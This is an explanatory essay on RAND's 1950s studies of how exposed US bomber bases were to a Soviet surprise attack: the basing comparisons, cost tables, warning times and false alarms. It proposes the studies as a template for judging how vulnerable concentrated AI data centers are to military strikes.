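# RAND's 1950s Air-Base Vulnerability Studies as a Template for Protecting AI Infrastructure

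## What were the RAND air-base studies, and why compare them with AI data centers?

The RAND air-base studies were secret analyses, running from 1951 to 1956, of whether American nuclear bombers could survive a surprise attack on their airfields. The RAND Corporation, a research organization in Santa Monica, California, conducted them for the US Air Force. RAND's analysts concluded that an attack could cripple most of the bomber force before it took off. From this, they argued more broadly that a powerful force exposed on a few sites can tempt an enemy to strike first. The studies have become relevant again because companies now concentrate much of the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI) at a small number of very large sites, and military writers have begun to discuss those sites as targets.

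### Bombers that could not reach their targets from home

Strategic Air Command (SAC), named in March 1946, was the part of the US Air Force that held the long-range nuclear bombers. The word "strategic" distinguished its task from "tactical" flying in support of armies in the field, as Moody explains in *Building a Strategic Air Force* (1995), an official Air Force history. SAC's bombers were to fly deep into an enemy's country and destroy the industry behind its armed forces. The purpose was deterrence, as planners hoped that a government expecting this reply would never start the war. Moody also describes strategic air power as the one form of military strength that the country could afford in peacetime. SAC grew from 9 understrength bomber groups in 1946 to 38 full wings in 1955, according to Vick and Ashby (2021) in *Winning the Battle of the Airfields*, a history of RAND's work on air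 bases. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, SAC's aircraft were the only way the United States could deliver a nuclear weapon.

Most of those aircraft could not reach the Soviet Union from bases in the United States and return. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) counted about 1,600 B-47 medium jet bombers and RB-47s, the reconnaissance version, in the force planned for 1956. The B-47's combat radius, the distance it could fly out with its load and still get back, was about 1,750 nautical miles (roughly 3,200 kilometers). SAC's 30 bases in the United States were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from the Soviet industrial heartland. One in-flight refueling from a KC-97 tanker added only about 1,000 nautical miles, according to figures in a 1957 RAND note, *Some Comments on the Capability of SAC*. That extended the radius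 to about 2,750 nautical miles, still 550 short of the nearest targets.

More tankers could close the gap, but relying on them would take more time as well as more money. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, told two Senate committees that a bomber needing two or three refuelings in the air would fly two or three missions a month instead of 15 or 20. RAND's *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* reproduces his testimony that, without better-placed bases, the Air Force would have to be five or six times as large to do the job efficiently.

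The Air Force therefore planned to move nearly all its combat-ready medium bombers to a network of about 70 overseas bases when war broke out. Roughly half were to be operating bases, where bombers are kept between missions with their crews, repair shops and supplies. The others were staging bases, which could serve as refueling bases, where a bomber lands for a few hours to take on fuel. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), a collection of writings by Albert and Roberta Wohlstetter, reports that Congress appropriated $3.5 billion for bases at home and abroad for fiscal year 1952 alone.

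On August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, sooner than most American observers had expected. An airfield close enough for American B-47 bombers to reach Soviet territory was also within easy reach of Soviet bombers. Air forces had attacked each other's airfields since the First World War, and commanders knew how to spread aircraft out, hide them and put them under cover. But RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) warned that one atom bomb dropped from even an obsolete aircraft could destroy a great many modern jets. Bases in the United States were farther away, but Soviet aircraft could reach a sizable part of the force there too.

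### RAND and systems analysis

RAND, short for "research and development," began as a project of the Army Air Forces, the Air Force's predecessor, to keep wartime scientists and engineers working on military questions. The first contract went to the Douglas Aircraft Company in March 1946, and RAND became an independent nonprofit in May 1948. It employed economists, mathematicians and social scientists as well as engineers, which made it well suited to the method that came to be called systems analysis.

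Systems analysis compares whole systems, not just individual aircraft, by their cost and their results against an opponent who adapts. It asks what a budget can achieve when it must pay for bombers, tankers, bases, supply lines and defenses, and when the enemy can choose the most damaging attack. In the base studies, the analysts described several complete ways of basing the bombers, estimated the cost of each, and worked out what a sensible Soviet commander could do to it and how many bombers would survive to reach their targets. Wohlstetter and colleagues organized the problem around four distances: from the base to the targets, to the best entry points through Soviet defenses, to the base's source of supply, and to the airfields from which the enemy could attack it. Moving a base changes all four. A base nearer the targets saves fuel and tankers, but it usually puts the bombers nearer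 to Soviet airfields.

According to Zarate and Sokolski, Wohlstetter also expected analysts to design new options as well as rank the existing ones, and he resolved uncertainties in favor of the option he expected to lose. If the official plan still lost after getting every benefit of the doubt, the case against it was much stronger. The 1956 report followed this rule by assuming that Soviet forces were at or below the official intelligence estimates and that the United States was readier than tests had shown. But the rule can fail when an intelligence estimate is far too high, because an assumption somewhat below it may also be too high.

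Albert Wohlstetter led the work. Before joining RAND in 1951, at first as a part-time consultant, he had studied mathematical logic, managed quality control in a wartime factory and tried to mass-produce prefabricated houses. Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen were economists, and Robert Lutz was an aeronautical engineer. None of the four had a background in military strategy as it was then understood, so the early work reads as a study of location, cost and loss.

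### The studies from 1951 to 1959

The Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters planners, asked RAND how SAC should base itself overseas. Charles Hitch, who headed RAND's economics division, offered the question to Wohlstetter in May 1951. Wohlstetter at first took it for a routine logistics exercise but changed his mind over a weekend. Work began that summer, and in 1952 General Vandenberg asked RAND to speed it up.

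The team delivered a short Top Secret summary, R-244-S, in March 1953 and spent months briefing it to a skeptical Air Force. The full report, R-266, followed in April 1954 and was about 400 pages long. It concluded that the planned overseas operating bases were too exposed, and favored basing bombers in the United States and using foreign bases mainly for refueling. In September 1956 RAND issued a second major report, R-290, which dealt more fully with bases inside the United States and with the long-range missiles the Soviet Union was expected to have by about 1960. R-290 recommended about fifty protective measures.

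All of this was secret. The public learned of the reasoning from *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), an essay that RAND released as P-1472. In it, Wohlstetter attacked the common belief that two countries with hydrogen bombs would automatically deter each other. *Foreign Affairs* published a version in January 1959, and it made him famous.

Vick and Ashby point out that the 1954 report analyzed the bases' weaknesses in great detail without explicitly discussing what they meant for deterrence. The 1956 report and the 1958 essay added that argument. The difference matters for any later use of the studies because the two parts rest on different kinds of evidence. Working out which base system loses fewer bombers for the money depends on distances, prices and weapon effects, while the argument about what an exposed force tempts an enemy to do depends on a judgment about how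 governments behave in a crisis, which is much harder to check.

### The vocabulary of attack and protection

Zarate and Sokolski credit Wohlstetter's team with coining the terms "first strike," an attack that opens a war, and "second strike," the retaliation a country can still deliver after absorbing one. A hundred bombers parked on one airfield make a formidable first-strike force, but they provide no second strike if a single bomb can destroy them all. Wohlstetter therefore judged deterrence by how many aircraft or missiles would survive an attack and could still receive orders, get through the enemy's defenses and hit their targets. He objected to measuring it by comparing the numbers each side had before a war.

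A country launches a preemptive attack because it believes the other side is about to strike, and a preventive attack because it believes the other side will be stronger later.

Strategic warning means signs that an enemy is preparing an attack, such as unusual movements of troops or aircraft. Tactical warning means detecting an attack already under way, for example when radar picks up approaching bombers. A commander with days of strategic warning can move a whole force, but with a few minutes of tactical warning he may be able to save only the aircraft that already have crews on board.

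The protective measures fall into four groups. Dispersal spreads valuable things over more sites, or farther apart within a site, so the attacker has to send a bigger raid, which is easier to detect. Hardening means building structures that can withstand a weapon's effects. Its value depends partly on the attacker's accuracy, which analysts express as the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of the weapons land. A shelter that can survive an explosion a mile away is a good investment against a missile with a CEP of three miles, but a poor one against a missile that lands within a few hundred yards. Active defense means intercepting or shooting down the attackers with fighters or antiaircraft missiles. Recovery means restoring useful operation after damage, through spares, repair teams and alternative sites.

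### What an AI data center holds

An AI data center is a building full of specialized chips and the electrical equipment, cooling and networks that keep them running. A campus is a group of such buildings on one site. "AI computing", or "compute", refers to the chips and their supporting equipment. The chips sit in tall metal racks. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) gives a current range of 30 to 100 kilowatts for a rack of AI servers, with some reaching 250. Above about 100 kilowatts, air cannot carry the heat away, so the operator must pipe liquid to the equipment. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank, estimates that a 100-megawatt AI data center needs about as much power as Dayton, Ohio, and contains some 2,700 tons of copper and more than 50,000 tons of concrete and structural steel.

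Developers use this equipment for training and inference. Training produces a model by running data through many chips, often for weeks or months, and tends to occupy dedicated facilities at a fairly steady load. Inference is running the finished model for users, and its load rises and falls with demand. Users are waiting for the answers, which is a reason to place inference near them, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The owner can copy these files to another site, but a rival may be able to steal them, as Wildeford warns in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. During a training run, developers also save checkpoints at intervals, which are copies of the current weights and the other data needed to resume training. If the site fails,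 they lose the work done since the last checkpoint, or much more if the only checkpoints were in the same building.

### The comparison and its precedents

In 1956 RAND described the American bomber force as "soft, relatively few, relatively undefended targets". The comparison with AI rests on the possibility that today's largest computing sites are also few, highly valuable and poorly protected against military attack. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the biggest American technology companies' 2026 spending on computing clusters at some $670 billion, about 2 percent of US economic output. In 1958 Wohlstetter was worried about losing one squadron of heavy bombers, which with its tankers and other equipment cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years. Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026,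 and Vogt and Kollars expect the largest new campuses to become high-value strategic targets (*Data Center Warfare*, Modern War Institute, 2026).

There are also obvious reasons to doubt the comparison. SAC's bombers existed to retaliate, so an enemy who destroyed them could avoid retaliation. A data center that trains models or answers customers' questions has at most an indirect role in deterrence. Unlike a bomber, a trained model can also be copied and stored on a disk in another state. The similarity in layout therefore does not settle whether RAND's conclusions apply to data centers, and some may while others may not.

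No published work appears to apply the base studies to AI. Clancy and Naugle come closest. They liken AI computing to airpower, training to aircraft design, inference to daily flying, and data centers to the airfields on Cold War target lists. But their paper is a qualitative model of how nations compete for chips, power, water and skilled people. It does not compare how much would survive an attack under alternative layouts, and its main list of sources includes none of the RAND base studies.

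Most other comparisons draw on nuclear deterrence in general. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) asks whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) could upset the balance that second-strike forces created between the great powers. A larger debate concerns Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the 2025 proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Delaney reviews that debate in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), and Hendrycks and Khoja answer critics in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). These works mainly discuss whether threats of sabotage would work and whether they would keep the peace. RAND's earlier and more practical question, how to arrange a valuable force so that enough of it survives an attack at a bearable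 cost, has received much less attention for AI. The following sections therefore base their detailed comparison on the original reports.

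## How did the 1954 study compare ways of basing bombers?

In R-266, Wohlstetter and colleagues asked what it would cost to destroy a given part of Soviet industry from each possible arrangement of bases if Soviet bombers were attacking those bases at the same time. Much of the report calculates that cost component by component. The components matter as much as the final ranking of the arrangements, because they show which facts the ranking depends on.

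### Four distances that pull in opposite directions

The farther a bomber must fly to its target, the more fuel it needs, and one way to carry more fuel is to build a bigger bomber. For one family of jet bombers that RAND modeled, raising the combat radius from 3,000 to 3,600 nautical miles increased the three-year cost of each aircraft by 60 percent, and no bomber in the family could reach 4,000. Larger bombers are also easier for fighters to intercept, so more of them are lost. RAND also considered nuclear-powered bombers and long-range missiles but expected neither to make much difference for about a decade.

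Tankers avoid the need for a giant bomber, but their cost rises in steps. A tanker burns fuel flying out and back, so the farther it goes, the less it can hand over, and each additional tanker adds less distance than the one before. Compared with an unrefueled B-47 at a radius of 1,750 nautical miles, a B-47 supported by tankers cost three times as much at 3,600 nautical miles, five times as much at 4,200, and ten times as much at 5,200. These multiples are consistent with the detailed cost tables, in which each $9.8 million bomber needed another $32.7 million for tankers and their supporting bases at 4,000 nautical miles, for a total of a little over four times the price of the bomber alone.

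Landing to refuel was far cheaper than refueling in the air. A refueling base with a long runway, fast pumps and a large stock of fuel added about 15 percent to the three-year cost of a wing of B-47s. The base could pump out its 6.6 million gallons in about six hours, while one KC-97 tanker could deliver about 60,000 gallons in a month. Building three times as many refueling bases as the traffic required, as insurance against losing some, would still add only about 40 percent to the wing's cost.

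The distance from a base to a good entry point through Soviet defenses affected how many bombers would be shot down. The shortest routes from the United States reach the Soviet Union from the north, where summer nights are too short to hide a bomber. Bombers entering from the south could fly in darkness even in summer. This mattered a great deal because RAND assumed the Soviets had the equivalent of 2,700 fighters able to fight by day but only 600 at night. If every bomber came from the north, the Soviet air force could also gather its day fighters there. Bases or refueling stops around the edge of the Soviet Union would force it to spread them out.

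Distance from the source of supply favored bases in the United States, though less than one might expect. In peacetime, running a wing from overseas operating bases cost over 50 percent more than running it from home. But once a wing was abroad, shipping supplies farther added little to the cost, even up to 10,000 miles. Local conditions could matter more. The air base at Thule, in northern Greenland, was to cost about $250 million, compared with $50 million to $60 million for a bomber base in the United States, and operating a wing from the Arctic cost more than twice as much as from a temperate region.

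Finally, the study considered each base's distance from Soviet airfields. A third of the planned overseas operating bases lay within reach of Soviet light bombers, and all of them lay within reach of Soviet medium bombers. The danger dropped sharply, rather than steadily with distance, once a base was well inside the American radar network, because its crews would then have time to fly the bombers away before an attack arrived. The analysts therefore distrusted words such as "overseas" and "intercontinental". Alaska is in North America, yet it was more exposed than Iceland or the Azores. Limestone, Maine, would have less than an hour's warning until the radar network grew, so as a place to park bombers it resembled Iceland more than Omaha.

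A forward base therefore saved fuel and opened better routes, but it cost more to run and was easier to attack. In the report's words, "the advantages of proximity appear, unfortunately, to be symmetrical". The analysts eased this trade-off by treating a base as a set of separate jobs that need not happen in the same place. Bombers land, refuel and take off there, but they also sit there for days while mechanics repair them and crews rest. A parked bomber is both the most valuable thing on a base and the easiest to destroy. Fuel in a buried tank is cheap and fairly hard to destroy, so the Air Force could keep the fuel near the enemy and the bombers far away.

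### Four ways to base the same force

Wohlstetter's team compared four complete systems.

| System | Where bombers stay between wartime missions | How they get the range to reach their targets |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas operating bases | Bases close to the Soviet Union | Mostly by starting nearby, with some tankers for northern targets |
| Intermediate overseas operating bases | Overseas bases farther back | Refueling in the air |
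| US bases with air refueling | The interior of the United States | Refueling in the air only |
| US bases with ground refueling | The interior of the United States | Short stops at overseas refueling bases, with a few tankers |

All four systems used the same bombers, kept most of them in the United States in peacetime, and included better arrangements for flying them off their home bases on warning. The advanced overseas system was an improved version of the Air Force's own plan, with more radar and antiaircraft defense, bombers parked farther apart, and shelters for people and supplies. The analysts picked routes and tankers to suit each system, then let the Soviet side arrange its fighters and bombers to exploit that system's weak points.

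RAND counted the cost of the interceptors, antiaircraft battalions, engineers, transport and medical units that each overseas system would need. It left out the American armies in Europe and most foreign aid, arguing that the United States would pay for them anyway. That choice is open to dispute because it helped every system that used foreign soil, including the one RAND came to prefer. Counting more of those costs would have narrowed the gap between ground and air refueling.

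Overseas bases also raised political problems. The planned bases were spread over some two dozen countries and territories, from Iceland to Ceylon, and an agreement for base rights took two or three years to negotiate. Host governments objected mainly to large numbers of American servicemen. A refueling base needed a permanent staff of only 149, apart from the troops who defended it, so RAND expected governments to accept it more readily than an operating base. Because the sites were so widely spread, a single political upset was unlikely to close most of them.

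### Choosing what to measure

Wohlstetter and colleagues argued that the only sensible measure was the cost of the whole force doing its job, because a base decision could change the number of bombers lost. The cost of the bases alone was the obvious measure, but it was misleading. Congress reviewed base construction item by item, in different subcommittees from those that reviewed aircraft, and Air Force rules encouraged builders to save concrete by parking bombers close together. This saved money but made the bombers a better target for an enemy bomb.

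The team took some time to find a measure that did this. In 1952 RAND's *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* defended an earlier measure, the cost per sortie (one mission by one aircraft). Bombers based overseas had shorter flights and could fly over two and a half times as many sorties in a given period as bombers based at home. By this measure, a home-based B-47 that refueled on the ground cost about two and a half times as much as one based overseas. But if the speed of the campaign did not matter, the relevant figure was the cost per bomber, and the two systems cost roughly the same. The paper found "no clear economic grounds for choice" between them. Neither measure counted the bombers that each side would destroy in the air, and the cost of defending overseas bases was still too uncertain to settle the matter.

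The 1954 report therefore compared the basing systems over a full campaign, in which the bombers had to destroy at least 80 out of 100 industrial aiming points within two months. The targets made up a large share of Soviet capacity in steel, petroleum, nitrogen compounds, aircraft engines and motor vehicles. The analysts set the campaign in summer, the season they thought a Soviet government would choose and the hardest one for the attackers. They required at least an even chance of survival for each crew and allowed no crew to complete more than one mission. The best system was the one that could meet these requirements at the lowest cost, counting three years of buying and operating the force in peacetime.

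The analysts also ran the test in reverse, giving each system the same budget and counting how many targets it could destroy. The two tests can give different margins because money left over for extra bombers is especially valuable once a raid is large enough to overwhelm the defenders. The same fighters must then deal with more aircraft, so each additional bomber has a better chance of getting through.

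### Refueling in the air or on the ground

The first campaign comparison covered the two systems based in the United States and left out Soviet attacks on the bases. For each target, the analysts traced a route from Maine or Washington State, through the refueling points and the edge of the Soviet defenses, to the target and back. They used the length of each leg to work out how many tankers were required. They then estimated how many Soviet fighters could reach the route, how many bombers those fighters and the missiles around the targets would shoot down, and how many bombers the force would need at the start to make up for these losses.

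The air-refueled campaign needed 1,177 B-47s and 1,284 tankers, while the ground-refueled campaign needed 813 B-47s and 182 tankers. At full price, air refueling cost $25.5 billion and ground refueling cost $10.2 billion. The analysts then subtracted the value of aircraft, bases and training that the Air Force already had or had committed itself to buying, since neither choice would recover that money. This left $21.4 billion for air refueling and $6.7 billion for ground refueling, which is how the report reached its headline figure that the air-refueled campaign cost 320 percent as much. Without the subtraction it cost 250 percent as much, so ground refueling was cheaper either way, but the size of its advantage depends partly on the accounting.

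The air-refueled system needed over 300 more bombers, even though both campaigns used the same type of bomber against the same targets, because tankers were so expensive that it did better with smaller raids. It kept more than half of its bombers in reserve and sent them forward as others were lost, so a smaller tanker fleet could serve the whole campaign. But smaller raids were less able to overwhelm the defenses, and the campaign took six strikes instead of four, so the bombers had to pass the same fighters more often. In effect, the system gave up bombers and crews to save tankers. Sending every available bomber on each strike, as the Air Force preferred, would have raised its cost to $28.3 billion.

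Many of the inputs were guesses, and competent analysts disagreed by a factor of ten about how many bombers Soviet defenses would shoot down. Wohlstetter and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation under different assumptions, again leaving out the value of what the Air Force already owned.

| Assumption | Air refueling ($ billion) | Ground refueling ($ billion) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original case | 21.4 | 6.7 |
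| Soviet air defenses twice as effective | 47.8 | 15.9 |
| Soviet air defenses one-fifth as effective | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Crews must have a 75 percent chance of survival | 40.4 | 13.7 |
| 300 target visits needed instead of 100 | 38.9 | 14.6 |
| Winter campaign, with far fewer losses to fighters | 7.1 | 2.1 |

The cost of the air-refueled campaign varies more than twentyfold in this table but stays at roughly three times the cost of ground refueling. RAND could therefore tell the Air Force with some confidence which method was cheaper, even though it could not say what the campaign would cost. The analysts had set out to look for large differences like this one, and said they had much less confidence in small ones.

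Many of the remaining assumptions favored air refueling. The study assumed that no bomber would be lost because it failed to meet its tanker, although bad weather alone could have caused such losses. It counted two targets as within reach of the air-refueled bombers when they were not. It also assumed that 10 percent of the bombers would drop out at each refueling stop on the ground. However, it favored ground refueling by leaving out the cost of defending the refueling bases and of any damage to them. That omission was serious because the most obvious objection to ground refueling was that the bases could be attacked.

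### Adding Soviet attacks on the bases

The final comparison covered all four systems and included those costs. In the lighter assumed attack, the Soviet Union committed 30 bombs of 100 kilotons each and 200 propeller-driven Tu-4 medium bombers to destroying SAC. In the heavier attack, it committed 120 bombs and 400 Tu-4s.

Under the lighter attack, ground refueling from US bases was the cheapest way to destroy the targets. Advanced overseas bases cost more than that but less than air refueling, which is why the Air Force's preference for them had been reasonable when the Soviet Union had few atomic bombs. The heavier attack destroyed so many bombers on the ground that the advanced overseas system came to cost as much as air refueling. The cost of the ground-refueled system changed comparatively little. Its bombers would spend only two or three hours at a refueling base near enemy territory,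 at irregular times, so most of the additional bombs would fall on runways with no bombers on them.

The calculation favored overseas operating bases in one respect, because it counted the bombers destroyed by the attack but not the indirect effects of losing crews, fuel, spare parts and repair shops. A bomber that survived on a wrecked base might have been unable to fly again for weeks.

The intermediate overseas bases did worst. They were far enough forward to save fuel, but being farther back made them hardly any safer, because a single atomic bomb could wreck most of the aircraft on a field. Distance did reduce the number of raids that a given Soviet bomber force could fly, which would have helped a good deal against ordinary explosives, since these do their damage through repeated attacks. The intermediate bases also lay outside the deep American radar network, so their bombers could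 not count on enough warning to escape. For this small gain in safety, the Air Force would have paid for many more tankers and for overseas supply.

The analysts also tried systems that mixed ground refueling with one of the other methods, such as refueling in the air before the attack and on the ground afterward. These compromises came out in the middle, as one would expect. The intermediate bases, by contrast, failed because safety improved in one large step at the edge of the radar network, and they were still outside it.

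The gaps between the systems grew wider when each had the same budget. The air-refueled system spent most of its money on tankers rather than bombers. The overseas systems spent theirs on supply lines, base defenses and bombers that would be destroyed on the ground, and the intermediate system had to pay for all of these. The ground-refueled system could spend more of its money on bombers that reached their targets. This also answered the question left open in 1952. Even if a bomber overseas could fly twice as many missions as one at home, the home-based force with ground refueling would destroy targets faster for the same money, because it could afford more bombers and would lose fewer of them on the ground.

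The preferred system was also feasible. It needed about as many bombers as the Air Force already planned to have, and somewhat fewer tankers. It could use the overseas sites already on the Air Force's list, with moderate changes. The air-refueled alternative could have required as many as 1,700 large tankers converted from the B-36 design.

### Preferring a system that can survive a bad estimate

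RAND's first tests compared the systems against a weak enemy and a strong one, but assumed that planners knew which they would face and bought the right number of spare bombers. In a real war, planners would not know this, so RAND also tested forces that had prepared for one level of attack and then met another. In one example, the air-refueled, ground-refueled and advanced overseas systems each had a budget of $40 billion and prepared for the heavier Soviet attack, but the enemy turned out to be somewhat stronger than that. The systems that depended on a carefully sized reserve were at a disadvantage because their reserve was now the wrong size.

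Wohlstetter and colleagues preferred a system whose performance changed little when the estimate of the enemy was wrong. Overseas operating bases could work if the Soviet Union had few bombs and used few of them against SAC. Relying on these bases was, in the report's words, a "gamble" that Soviet capabilities would be low and stay low. The Soviet government could defeat the plan by building more bombs, and American intelligence might not find out in time. Ground refueling depended much less on accurate intelligence. If the estimate was too low, the Air Force would lose somewhat more bombers than it expected but still have most of them.

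A planner who guards against a bad estimate may have to accept a worse result in the likely case to avoid a disaster in the unlikely one. Ground refueling was cheapest under both attacks that RAND tested, so the analysts did not face this tradeoff. It would have arisen only if the threat had been much smaller. The analysts acknowledged that overseas operating bases would look better if the Soviet ability to deliver atomic bombs proved far weaker than they expected, or if SAC destroyed it early in the war. They added that a refueling base could then be turned into an operating base.

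The result held across different numbers and sizes of Soviet bombs, but it assumed that radar would give the home bases enough warning to get their bombers into the air. All four systems depended on this warning, so the assumption had little effect on their ranking. However, a weapon that arrived without warning would endanger bombers parked anywhere in the United States.

### The limits of the comparison

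Most of the campaigns used a single set of targets, Soviet industry, which was less urgent to destroy than SAC's other targets. As the report notes, losing a steel mill a month earlier or later might make little difference to the fighting, because steel takes many months to become weapons at the front. SAC was also supposed to destroy Soviet bombers before they could attack the United States, and to slow a Soviet army advancing into Western Europe. Overseas operating bases had an advantage in slowing an army, since their bombers could respond more quickly as the battle changed. The analysts accepted this and suggested that the Air Force might keep some overseas operating bases for that purpose. They did not try to judge how much destroying any of these targets would contribute to winning a war.

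The campaigns also included only programmed bombers, the types the Air Force had already decided to buy. This was reasonable for a decision about the late 1950s, and the team checked that the result was not unique to the B-47. Ground refueling cost 57 percent as much as air refueling for the B-52 and about half as much for the older B-36. But a country that knew it would base its bombers at home might design different ones, and R-266 could not show which combination of aircraft and bases would have been best if both choices had been open.

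The calculations also do not cover deterrence. In every campaign, the report assumes that the Soviet Union decides to attack, whether the bombers are easy or hard to destroy. It does observe in passing that the arrangement of American forces at Pearl Harbor "invited rather than deterred" the Japanese attack.

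## What changed when missiles took away the warning?

The 1954 base study recommended keeping most bombers at home because radar would give their crews time to fly them away from an approaching raid. The intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that crosses between continents in about half an hour, threatened to remove that time. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954), an internal RAND paper (D-2270) that took a first look at the problem, estimated that radars near the bases would give only two and a half to three minutes' notice. It calculated that about 150 missiles could destroy over 80 percent of the strategic bombers, even if the Air Force carried out every defense then planned and those RAND had recommended. R-290, the larger report of 1956, considered both missiles and bombers and concluded that SAC could not count on much warning of a well-planned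 bomber attack either.

### A simulated attack in 1961

For R-290, RAND tested the planned force in map exercises. Engineers, meteorologists, physicists and Air Force officers experienced in bomber operations plotted Soviet attacks, including routes, altitudes, navigation checkpoints and winds. The attacking forces ranged from 56 bombers to many hundreds.

In one exercise, set in 1961, some 500 Soviet heavy bombers carry one-megaton bombs along fairly direct routes. Radars first detect them at the Distant Early Warning (DEW) line, a chain of stations then under construction across the far north of the continent. The bombers reach SAC's bases, on average, more than four hours later. Even under optimistic assumptions about how many the American defenders shoot down, about 120 reach their bomb-release points. Only 12 percent of SAC's aircraft get away ready for combat, with a full crew and a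 working bombing system.

Most of the other 88 percent survived the first wave, because four hours was enough time to fly them elsewhere. But they had scattered to other airfields, short of fuel and often without bombs, mechanics or complete crews, and a second wave could hit them there. The 12 percent figure is based on SAC's response times in 1956, with no aircraft on alert. SAC hoped to keep a third of its force on alert by 1961. With that many on alert, slightly more than a third of the force would have left ready to fight, but RAND doubted that SAC had enough skilled mechanics to achieve this.

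### An enemy who does not cooperate

A large, direct raid was also the attack American forces were best prepared to meet. RAND complained that official war games, some played at the highest levels, had given false reassurance. In these games the Soviet attack devastated the United States, but SAC still struck back with great force. The organizers had fixed the amount of warning in advance instead of letting the enemy try to reduce it, and they often sent the attackers straight into the strongest defenses. Such games might train the defenders, but they could not measure the ability to retaliate against a "sensible, uncooperative enemy".

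An Air Force exercise, Operation TAILWIND, supports the complaint. In July 1953, SAC sent 94 bombers against the American air defenses at night and in bad weather, and the exercise revealed serious weaknesses, according to *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history written for the Defense Department.

The attacker needed fewer aircraft when the map exercises let him choose his tactics. The Soviet Bear bomber would soon have the range to fly around the end of the DEW line and approach from the south. In an attack by 300 Bears on such routes, over half of SAC's bases had less than an hour's warning. With no bombers on alert, slightly more than 30 percent of the force survived and only a few percent took off ready for combat. If a third of the force could take off within 15 minutes, nearly all of that third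 escaped, but almost all the other aircraft were lost.

A still smaller raid, set in 1956, used 56 bombers against SAC's 29 home bases. They approached in darkness through gaps in the radar cover, mostly one at a time. Only one unidentified aircraft would have appeared early enough to give useful warning, and the air defense system routinely dealt with such aircraft. The analysts calculated that the raid would damage or destroy 86 percent of SAC's bombers. They allowed for breakdowns and navigation errors, but they could not calculate whether Soviet crews would carry out so delicate a plan on the first attempt.

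The success of so small a raid was an argument for dispersal. More bases would never outnumber Soviet bombs, but they would force the attacker to send more aircraft, which radar was more likely to notice.

### Why signs of an attack are ambiguous

RAND thought it dangerous for SAC to depend on strategic warning, which could give it days instead of hours. Even with evidence of Soviet preparations, an honest intelligence officer asked whether the Soviets were going to attack could at most answer "Perhaps", because a government can call off an attack until its forces are irretrievably committed.

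The attacker can also weaken the evidence by tightening secrecy, or by flying long training missions from forward bases so often that the real attack looks like another exercise. According to one American intelligence estimate, the Soviet Union could launch 250 aircraft in 1955 without giving any sign beforehand.

A commander who sent the bombers to their targets on an ambiguous warning would start a world war, possibly by mistake. Even an alert strained the force, because crews and mechanics were scarce and a long alert used up time they needed for training. Secret intelligence, however good, could not deter a Soviet government that did not know the United States had it.

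R-290 used the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 to illustrate this choice. American commanders had many indications of danger, but none specific enough to justify giving up training to protect their forces at once. The report drew on research by Roberta Wohlstetter, a RAND historian married to Albert Wohlstetter. Her later book, *Pearl Harbor*, described evidence scattered among government agencies and lost among signals that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia.

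Her research also showed that a government can badly misjudge the risks its enemy will accept. On November 26, 1941, officers at an Army staff conference thought a Japanese attack improbable because the hazards for Japan were too great. Japanese planners had been debating since April whether their chances were 60 to 40 or 40 to 60. Most favored the lower figure, but Japan attacked anyway. RAND pointed out that Americans had known far more about Japanese plans in 1941 than they knew about Soviet plans in 1956. The case shows that good intelligence and a sensible estimate of the enemy's interests do not guarantee warning, although a single case chosen because warning failed cannot show how often it fails.

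RAND still wanted SAC to act on ambiguous warnings, but to scale its response to the strength of the evidence. On weak evidence, SAC could call in crews and prepare aircraft. On stronger evidence, bombers could take off under a "fail-safe" procedure, flying to a set point and turning back unless they received an order to continue. SAC would not fire missiles on such evidence, because it could not recall them. The analysts accepted that SAC would respond to many false alarms, because a force that waited for certainty might react too late to a real attack, and each false alarm would double as a drill.

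They also proposed a bomb alarm, with detectors around every base that would alert all the other bases as soon as they sensed a nuclear explosion. It would cost about $3 million to develop and install and $300,000 a year to maintain. The warning would come very late, but it would be hard to misinterpret.

### Fifteen minutes of missile warning

By 1956 the Air Force was planning on distant radars to give about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack. RAND listed reasons the Air Force might not get those 15 minutes. Meteor trails could resemble missiles, the sun could blind radars pointed toward it, and Soviet ships and aircraft could jam them from outside American and Canadian territory. Missiles fired on low paths from the nearest Soviet territory could reach many bases in 15 minutes or less, leaving even less time after detection. Missiles launched from the sea could go around a northern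 radar line, as Bear bombers could.

The radars turned out to give more warning than this. By the early 1960s, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System could give about 15 minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. Infrared satellites later gave 25 to 30 minutes for missiles launched from land. Wainstein and colleagues record that the DEW line was virtually complete by 1960, but by then the expected arrival of missiles had already led the government to cut back its defenses against bombers.

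Warnings remained ambiguous even as the equipment improved. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack. In November 1979 software for simulating an attack fed false data into the live warning displays, and ten fighters took off. In June 1980 a computer fault, which the Pentagon blamed on a 46-cent chip, produced false warnings of submarine-launched missiles, and SAC's bomber crews started their engines. In 1979 and 1980, officers checked the radars and satellites, found no attack, and stood the forces down.

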